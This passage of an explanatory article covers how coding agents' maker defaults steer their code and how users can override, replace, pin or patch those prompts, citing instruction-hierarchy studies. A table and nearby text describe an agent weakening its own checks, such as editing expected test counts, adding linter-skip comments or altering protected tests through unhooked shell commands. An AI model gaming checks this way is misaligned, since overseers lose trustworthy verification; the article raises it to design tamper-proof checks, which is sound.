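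These studies mostly used ordinary context files with overviews, commands and conventions. They measured whether the code passed hidden tests, so they can't show whether an objective in the file led the agent to choose the better of several designs that pass. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. A sentence about the four processes could meet that standard, unlike a general description of the project.

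### When the user and the system prompt disagree

Model makers publish an intended order of authority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and has five levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists them as root, system, developer, user and guideline. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) notes that in the spec's 2024 version, messages from developers, who build products on the model, override the user's. The model should reject only the conflicting part of a request and help with the rest, which is the goal in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025).

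Makers rarely intend their preference for simple code to overrule a user who asks for a more complete solution, although this order, read literally, would allow it. Many such preferences are defaults that a user may change, and the wording often shows it, as in Claude Code's former ban on comments "unless asked". OpenAI's order ranks guidelines below the user for the same reason.

Other instructions are rules that a user may not change, such as refusing to improve malware, staying within certain folders, or avoiding packages an employer hasn't approved. Words such as "prefer" and "by default" suggest that an instruction is a default. It is also probably a default if ignoring it would affect only the user's own code. If ignoring it could affect other people's security or breach an organisation's policy, the user should raise it with whoever set the rule instead of looking for wording that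 gets around it.

A well-written objective can avoid conflicting with the maker's prompt. "Ignore any instruction to keep things simple" contradicts that prompt, so the agent can follow only one of them. "Use the simplest solution that passes these two tests" is compatible with the maker's instruction to keep things simple, so the agent can follow both.

It also helps to know where the user's text appears in what the agent sends to the model. According to Bolin's account, Codex puts the text of AGENTS.md in a user-role message before the user's request. Claude Code likewise sends CLAUDE.md as a user message after its system prompt. Judging by its role, a context file has the user's authority, not the maker's. But the maker's text can also come after the user's. In a request that Paixão and colleagues captured from Claude Code 2.1.243, a system message listing the available skills follows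 the user's prompt. These layouts change, so users should check a request captured from their own release.

### Which instructions models follow in practice

Models often keep to the intended order of priority, but not reliably. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports tests of 32 model configurations by the security company HiddenLayer. When a user's request conflicted with a restriction in the system prompt, the models upheld the restriction in 84.6% of cases on average. Overall scores, which also cover instructions planted in tool results, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The restrictions were firm, such as forbidden words or tools. Models may abandon a mild preference for short code more easily, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

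The position of an instruction can matter as much as its rank. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how the instructions reached the model. They scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models on tasks that involved choices such as where to save a file or how to name fields.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model usually followed the later message, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the system message. At most 2.9% of the replies to a pair of conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged,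 so a user can't count on a warning.

Laddha and colleagues tested no Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini models. Anthropic has said that earlier Claude models were more likely to follow instructions near the end of their context. This resembles the Qwen result, but Anthropic hasn't published figures.

Users should edit an old rule instead of adding a contrary one below it. If a context file says "keep changes minimal" near the top and "prefer complete solutions" at the bottom, the models in this study would usually have followed the first. When a request departs from the context file, the user should also say so, with a sentence such as "For this task, correctness across processes matters more than the rule about minimal changes in AGENTS.md."

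Long lists of priorities are unreliable too. Zhang and colleagues gave models 427 coding tasks, each with 12 style instructions. Many of the instructions conflicted, and each had a number showing its priority. A model passed only if its code worked and followed every instruction that wasn't overridden by a higher-priority one, about six per task. Across these and 426 other tasks, the best models passed fewer than half. This is partly because a model with an independent 86% chance of following each of six instructions will follow all six only about 40% of the time (0.86⁶). So an ordered list of three or four goals is safer than a page of them.

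### Checks that the agent can't reinterpret

An agent has to interpret an instruction in a context file, and it can conclude that the instruction doesn't apply. The file also gives no signal when the agent breaks the instruction. A program that checks the result applies the same rule every time and returns an error that the agent can act on.

| Objective | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
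| The limit holds across processes | A test that runs all four | The shared database fails, which the test doesn't cover |
| New packages need approval | A script that rejects changes to the dependency file | The agent copies a package's code into the project |
| Code follows the team's conventions | A linter, which checks source code against fixed rules without running it | The code meets every rule but has a poor design |
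| The agent leaves the acceptance tests alone | A hook that blocks edits to those files | The agent changes them through a shell command that the hook doesn't inspect |

An agent that can edit a check can also weaken it. It might change the expected number of successes from 100 to 400, or add a comment that makes the linter skip a line. The final run should therefore use a copy of the tests and linter settings that the agent can't change, such as one kept on the server that checks every proposed change before the team accepts it.

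Anthropic suggests using a detailed test suite as a specification, and also writing rubrics that separate verifier agents apply to the work. A rubric can cover qualities that are hard to test, such as whether an interface is well designed. But the verifier is also a model, so it can misinterpret the rubric much as the first agent can misinterpret the request.

Automated checks suit requirements that the user can state exactly. A preference such as "few dependencies" is harder to enforce with a script. If the script rejects every new package, the preference becomes a ban, and the agent may write its own code to verify login tokens instead of using a library. A script that holds the change until a person approves the package limits new dependencies without banning them.

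### When the new objective goes too far

A user's instruction can become a proxy for what they want, just as a maker's can. Suppose the developer, annoyed by the in-memory counter, adds "always write complete, production-ready solutions" to the context file. They then ask for a script to rename some photos, and the agent writes a configuration system, automatic retries and a test suite. The new instruction has made the agent write too much code instead of too little. The Claude Code patch that replaced simplicity rules with thoroughness rules carried the same risk.

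Acceptance tests can go wrong in this way too, as the limit of 25 per process shows. Adding a second test that fails when the agent takes the obvious shortcut makes the proxy harder to exploit.

A narrower instruction does less damage. "Handle a lost database connection and two simultaneous requests" lists the cases that matter, whereas "handle all edge cases" sets no limit. It is also safer to try an instruction in the request first and move it to the context file only after it has proved useful on several tasks. The paired tests described earlier can show whether it helps, and they should include a few small tasks, where over-building is easiest to see.

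### Asking for two solutions

Sometimes the user doesn't know which quality should win. A developer may be unable to say how exact a rate limit must be until they see what exactness costs. They can ask the agent to compare options before it writes any code:

> Before you write code, describe two solutions that behave differently in at least one situation. For each, give the approximate size, any new dependencies and a case where it fails. Then recommend one and explain which of my goals led you to choose it.

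Without the request for different behaviour, the agent might offer two versions of an in-memory counter, which would look like a choice but have the same fault.

The developer can check the agent's reason for its recommendation. If the agent recommends the in-memory counter because "the service runs as a single process", but it actually runs as several, the developer can correct the mistake in one sentence. If both options are described accurately and the choice is still unclear, the developer can have the agent build the smaller one and turn its stated failure case into a test. Comparing options takes an extra exchange, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where the application stores its data.

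## How to change or remove the defaults themselves

When a developer states an objective, the maker's instructions stay in the request, and the agent sometimes still follows them instead. A developer whose agent keeps writing in-memory counters despite a rule about the four processes can change the defaults themselves. The table lists the controls, most of them Claude Code's, from easiest to hardest to undo. The later ones also remove or freeze text the developer didn't want to change, so it makes sense to start at the top.

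| Control | How to use it | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | `/effort` or `--effort` | All instruction text |
| Plugins, hooks and skills off | `/plugin`, or `--safe-mode` for one session | The maker's instructions, and hooks that the organisation manages |
| Output style | `/output-style` | Tool descriptions and most subagents' prompts |
| Added text | `--append-system-prompt` | All existing text |
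| Replaced system prompt | `--system-prompt`; in Codex, a prompt file named in the configuration | Tool descriptions, context files, hook text and subagents' prompts |
| Pinned version | Install a numbered release and set `DISABLE_UPDATES` | All of that release's text, though remote feature flags can still change what the agent sends |
| Patched program | A third-party script | Any text that the script fails to match |
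| Open-source agent | Edit the prompts in Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or OpenCode | Text that the provider adds on its servers |

### Effort, plugins and output styles

Raising the reasoning effort doesn't change any text, and the user can undo it with one command, but it takes more time and uses more tokens. The `--effort` option lasts for one session, according to Anthropic's *CLI reference*. If the level doesn't change, the cause may be the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL`, which overrides both `--effort` and `/effort`, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*.

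Subagents need a separate check. A subagent on a different model from the main conversation used to run at the session's effort level. According to the changelog for 3 November (Anthropic, 2026), it now runs at its own model's saved or default level, so raising the main session to xhigh may leave a cheaper subagent at a lower level. The previous release added `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_EFFORT`, which sets a level for subagents when nothing else specifies one.

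To test whether a plugin or hook causes a habit, the user can start a session with `--safe-mode`, which loads no plugins, skills, output styles or CLAUDE.md files, and no hooks except those the organisation manages. If several runs still produce the in-memory counter, the cause probably lies elsewhere. The option is unsuitable for daily work because it also switches off the user's own rules. Once the user has found the plugin responsible, they can disable only that plugin.

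Two of Claude Code's built-in output styles make hidden choices easier to notice. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes Explanatory, in which Claude briefly explains why it made its choices, and Learning, in which it leaves the user to write the code for some design decisions. Either might reveal the choice of where to store the count. Both keep Anthropic's engineering instructions, so the default still applies.

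A third style, Concise, shortens the agent's messages. Anthropic says the engineering work is just as thorough. But the April 2026 word limits had also passed weeks of internal testing, so it's worth trying the style on a few saved tasks first.

A custom style drops the built-in engineering instructions unless its file contains `keep-coding-instructions: true`. Claude Code ignores misspelled fields without reporting an error, so a typo in that field's name also drops the instructions. Custom styles don't affect most subagents, which have their own prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a plugin can also override the user's choice of style with the `force-for-plugin` field, which applies the plugin's style whenever the plugin is enabled.

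Only Claude Code's full system prompt contains the engineering instructions, and Anthropic's most advanced models normally get a shorter prompt. Users can choose between the two with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SIMPLE_SYSTEM_PROMPT`. Setting it to `0` selects the full prompt on any model. Anthropic says the variable pins the shorter prompt "on or off", so setting it to `1` should remove the simplicity rules that Product Compass found in Sonnet 5's prompt, without a patch. But Anthropic reported that the shorter prompt caused no measurable loss only in its most advanced models, and Sonnet 5 may perform worse without some of the missing text. Running the same tasks with each value would show what the user gains or loses.

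### Adding to the system prompt or replacing it

Text added with `--append-system-prompt` goes at the end of the maker's prompt and removes nothing, so Anthropic considers this the lowest-risk way to customise the prompt. However, any default that the new text contradicts stays in the prompt, and the model has to reconcile the two. The added text lasts for one session and doesn't apply to subagents. `--append-subagent-system-prompt` adds text to most subagents' prompts, but it works only in non-interactive runs.

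Moving a rule from CLAUDE.md to the system prompt probably gains little. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, a rule has "marginally less weight" with the model if it arrives in a user message instead. Claude Code also prefaces CLAUDE.md with a statement that its contents override default behaviour.

Replacing the prompt removes an unwanted objective along with the rest of its text, including the guidance on using tools and the security and safety instructions. The harness still enforces permission rules, so the loss matters most for commands the user has already allowed. If an agent may run any shell command without asking, its instructions are one of the few things that discourage it from deleting the wrong folder.

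The replacement prompt should also explain system reminders, the messages Claude Code inserts during a session. Otherwise, nothing in the prompt indicates to the model that hook output and the text of CLAUDE.md come from the program, not the user.

Users who replace the prompt also miss the maker's later corrections, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. Someone who copied Claude Code's prompt on 17 April 2026 to edit one line would have kept the 25-word limit after Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. To get the corrections, users have to compare their copy with each new release and merge the changes by hand.

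Even replacing the whole system prompt does not change the tool descriptions. The shell tool's description includes the built-in instructions for commits and pull requests, so the model still receives them. Setting `includeGitInstructions` to `false` removes these instructions, and setting both attribution keys to empty strings removes the instruction to credit Claude as co-author. For other tools, the only documented control is to remove the tool itself by passing its name to `--disallowedTools`. This should work well for the tool that coordinates several agents, which has a long description and which many users never need.

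Most coding work doesn't require replacing the default system prompt. Anthropic recommends a custom prompt for agents of a different kind from Claude Code, such as a support bot or an agent that runs without human approval.

### Pinning a version

Pinning the version keeps the current defaults and prevents updates from introducing new ones. Anthropic lets users install Claude Code by version number. The variable `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` then stops background updates, and `DISABLE_UPDATES` also blocks manual ones.

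A pinned version of Claude Code can still change its behaviour, because it fetches feature flags from Anthropic's servers and those flags can control which instructions it sends. The release of 6 November 2026 added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, that stops the fetching and leaves every flag at its built-in value. Earlier releases don't have it. Setting the variable also makes some features work differently. For example, in auto mode, which normally approves safe actions by itself, Claude Code may ask about or refuse calls that the server can't check.

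The main drawback of pinning a version is missing security fixes and new protections. On 3 November, for example, Claude Code added a confirmation prompt that appears before a web or shell tool call sends the user's account email address over the network. A session pinned to an October release would send the address without this prompt. New models can also require a newer version. A pin is therefore best kept temporary, with a set review date.

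The stable release channel is a milder alternative. It serves a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions. A week's delay would probably have spared users the April word limits, which lasted four days, but it would not have spared them the lower effort default, which lasted almost five weeks.

### Patching the installed program

A patch changes one sentence and leaves the rest of the prompt in place, so the user still gets the maker's other corrections. The script by roman01la replaced simplicity rules with thoroughness rules. It installed a version of Claude Code that came as readable JavaScript, replaced exact strings in that file, and pointed the `claude` command to the patched copy.

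Exact matching fails as soon as the maker changes a word in a passage. The script then reports that it skipped the passage, but in automatic mode the report goes only to a log file. A general warning appears only when more than three of the eleven passages are missing. Release 2.1.100 was missing exactly three, so its users would not have seen this warning. After patching, the script checks that the program starts, but this doesn't show whether the new text reaches the model.

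The method has probably stopped working. Anthropic now distributes the same compiled program through npm as through its own installer, and roman01la wrote that integrity checks prevented patching the compiled version. A Hacker News commenter edited the compiled file inside the VS Code extension anyway, replacing sentences with new ones of the same length, but did not report whether it worked. Another commenter adapted the patches for tweakcc, a customisation tool from Piebald.

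Patching also makes it harder to confirm that a copy of the program is genuine. Anthropic publishes a signed list of checksums for this purpose, but a patched copy won't match it, so the user can no longer tell their own edit from an attacker's. Claude Code is also closed source, and its licence may not allow modification, so a company should read the licence before giving patched copies to its staff.

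### Moving to an agent with an open prompt

Codex and OpenCode have open-source licences that allow modification, so a developer can edit the sentence that sets a default in the source code and keep the change in a private copy of the project. If the maker later rewrites the same sentence, the version-control system reports a conflict for the developer to resolve. This is safer than a patch that stops matching without warning. However, the developer has to merge and rebuild for every release, and delaying this work carries the same security risk as pinning an old version.

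Switching agents changes all the defaults. A team that leaves Claude Code because of one rule about abstractions gets a new set of rules it has never read. If that rule is the team's only complaint, appending a sentence to override it takes much less work.

### Checking that the change worked

After any of these changes, the user should capture a request and check that it contains the new sentence and no longer contains the old one, unless they only added text. The capture should include a subagent's request and the tool descriptions.

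The capture has to come from a new session. Since release 2.1.265, Claude Code has recorded an appended or replaced prompt on the first request and reused that record until the session is compacted. A user who edits the prompt and resumes an old conversation would still be testing the old wording. While experimenting, they can turn the recording off with `--system-prompt-snapshot off`, though this loses some caching.

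A correct capture shows only that the new instruction was delivered. To see its effect, the user can rerun a few saved tasks, including one where the old default caused a fault and a small one where the new instruction might cause over-building. For the rate limiter, the test with four processes shows clearly whether the instruction worked.

Both checks need repeating after updates. Claude Code's changelog has entries for seven dates between 30 October and 10 November 2026. Paixão and colleagues measured a 29% rate of change in the instructions and tool definitions. At that rate, if updates are independent, the chance that all seven leave both unchanged is 0.71⁷, or about 9%. Updates can also change the controls. Anthropic removed the `/output-style` command in release 2.1.91 and restored it in 2.1.269, so a written procedure that relied on it would have failed between those releases.

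### How a team can keep this up

A team can keep its choices in `.claude/settings.json`, which Claude Code reads from the repository, so that changes to the effort level, output style or plugins can go through the same review as code changes. Reviewers should ask what each change is for and record the answer, because a later reader can't judge whether a setting is still needed without knowing its purpose.

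A team that wants high effort as a starting point can set `effortLevel` in the shared project file, and developers can still use `/effort` to lower it for a trivial task. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` in the same file would override `/effort`, so developers couldn't use that command to lower it. A developer's local settings take precedence over the project's, so the shared file doesn't guarantee that everyone has the same setup.

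For this reason each change to the code should carry a short record of how the agent produced it, for instance in the pull request:

> Claude Code 2.1.299, Opus 5.5, effort high, default style, Ponytail off

If faults become more common, the team can look for a version or setting that the faulty changes share. It then has to check whether that version or setting is less common among the other changes. If 80% of all changes came from sessions at medium effort, finding that eight out of ten faulty changes did too is no evidence against medium effort.

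Shared plugins need one owner, who reads the changes to their files before the team updates them. Ponytail's order of preference changed between June and version 5, and someone who had approved the June order wouldn't have known about the new one without reading the changes. The owner could also use the latest release of the agent and rerun the saved tasks while everyone else stays on the stable channel. That gives the team about a week to notice a new default before it reaches everyone.

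Administrators can use managed settings to enforce a release channel and a minimum and maximum version. Claude Code won't start if its version is outside that range. Since 31 October 2026, settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic for Team and Enterprise accounts have applied without an approval prompt. An administrator who lowers the effort level to save money should therefore tell the developers, who no longer see a prompt to approve the change.

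### What makers have undertaken

After the complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing the ablations that measure the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model would apply only to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable would go through a waiting period, wider evaluations and a gradual rollout. More of Anthropic's staff would also use the same build as the public.

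Line-by-line ablation had already identified the word limits as harmful, which is a reason to expect the tests to help. The last commitment addresses another weakness. Willison reports from a conversation with the Claude Code team that new features go to Anthropic's employees first and reach the public only if those employees keep using them. Employees may keep using a feature that saves them time without noticing a small drop in code quality, so this filter wouldn't replace an evaluation.

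Gradual rollouts protect most users from a bad default, but they can also give two colleagues' agents different instructions, even on the same version. Each colleague would need to capture their own agent's instructions to find out.

Anthropic did not promise to publish the prompt or its test results. In 2025, it stated in its documentation that it did not publish Claude Code's system prompt there, though it did publish those of its chat apps. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed and explained its old rule on comments, but only when it announced the replacement.

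A default that trades quality for lower cost needs more than a line in a changelog. The November change to subagents' effort levels was one of 17 additions and changes listed that day. The entry omits whether the new levels are usually higher or lower and how they affected the quality of the results. A better notice would give the old and new values, the measured effect on cost and quality, and the command that restores the old behaviour.

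### The argument over disclosure

Makers have reasons for keeping their prompts private and limiting what users can change. One is that customized prompts are harder to support. If users could turn each of the eleven passages in roman01la's patch on or off, there would be 2¹¹, or 2,048, versions of the prompt, too many for anyone to test. Lines also interact, as the April word limits did with other changes, so deleting a harmless-looking line could cause a fault that the maker has never seen.

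This is a good argument against supporting every edited prompt, but publishing the text adds no new versions to test. A maker can also ask users to reproduce a fault with the standard configuration before reporting it, and Claude Code already has `--safe-mode` for this. A maker can offer a switch for one passage that many users want to change, as with `includeGitInstructions`, without offering one for every line.

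Another reason is that publishing safety instructions could help someone find wording that gets around them, and an easy way to remove them would leave more people running agents without them. The first concern is weaker for a program on the user's own computer, because anyone can capture the text or look it up in Piebald's archive. Anthropic also publishes restrictions in its chat prompts. Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section on not reproducing song lyrics.

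The worry about removal is more serious, although Claude Code's documented `--system-prompt` option already removes the safety text. Makers could reduce the problem by separating safety instructions from coding preferences. If users could turn off only the preference for short code, fewer would have a reason to replace the whole prompt. If a maker withholds a passage, it should mark the gap so that readers don't mistake the published version for the complete one.

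The third reason is commercial, since a good prompt takes months of testing and a rival could copy it in minutes. But rivals can capture requests as easily as anyone else. Most of OpenCode's instructions matched Claude Code's in June 2025, so secrecy did not prevent copying in that case. The evaluations used to develop a prompt are harder to copy, and a maker can report the test result for a line of the prompt without releasing the test.

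OpenAI publishes Codex's instructions and still competes with Anthropic, which suggests that a company can disclose its prompts and stay competitive. But disclosure is a limited remedy. Most Claude Code users kept medium effort even after Anthropic displayed the setting more clearly, and fewer people will read a published prompt of many thousands of characters than a notice on the screen. For a default that affects quality, the most useful addition to the published prompt is a report of how the agent's code changed when the maker removed the line that sets the default.
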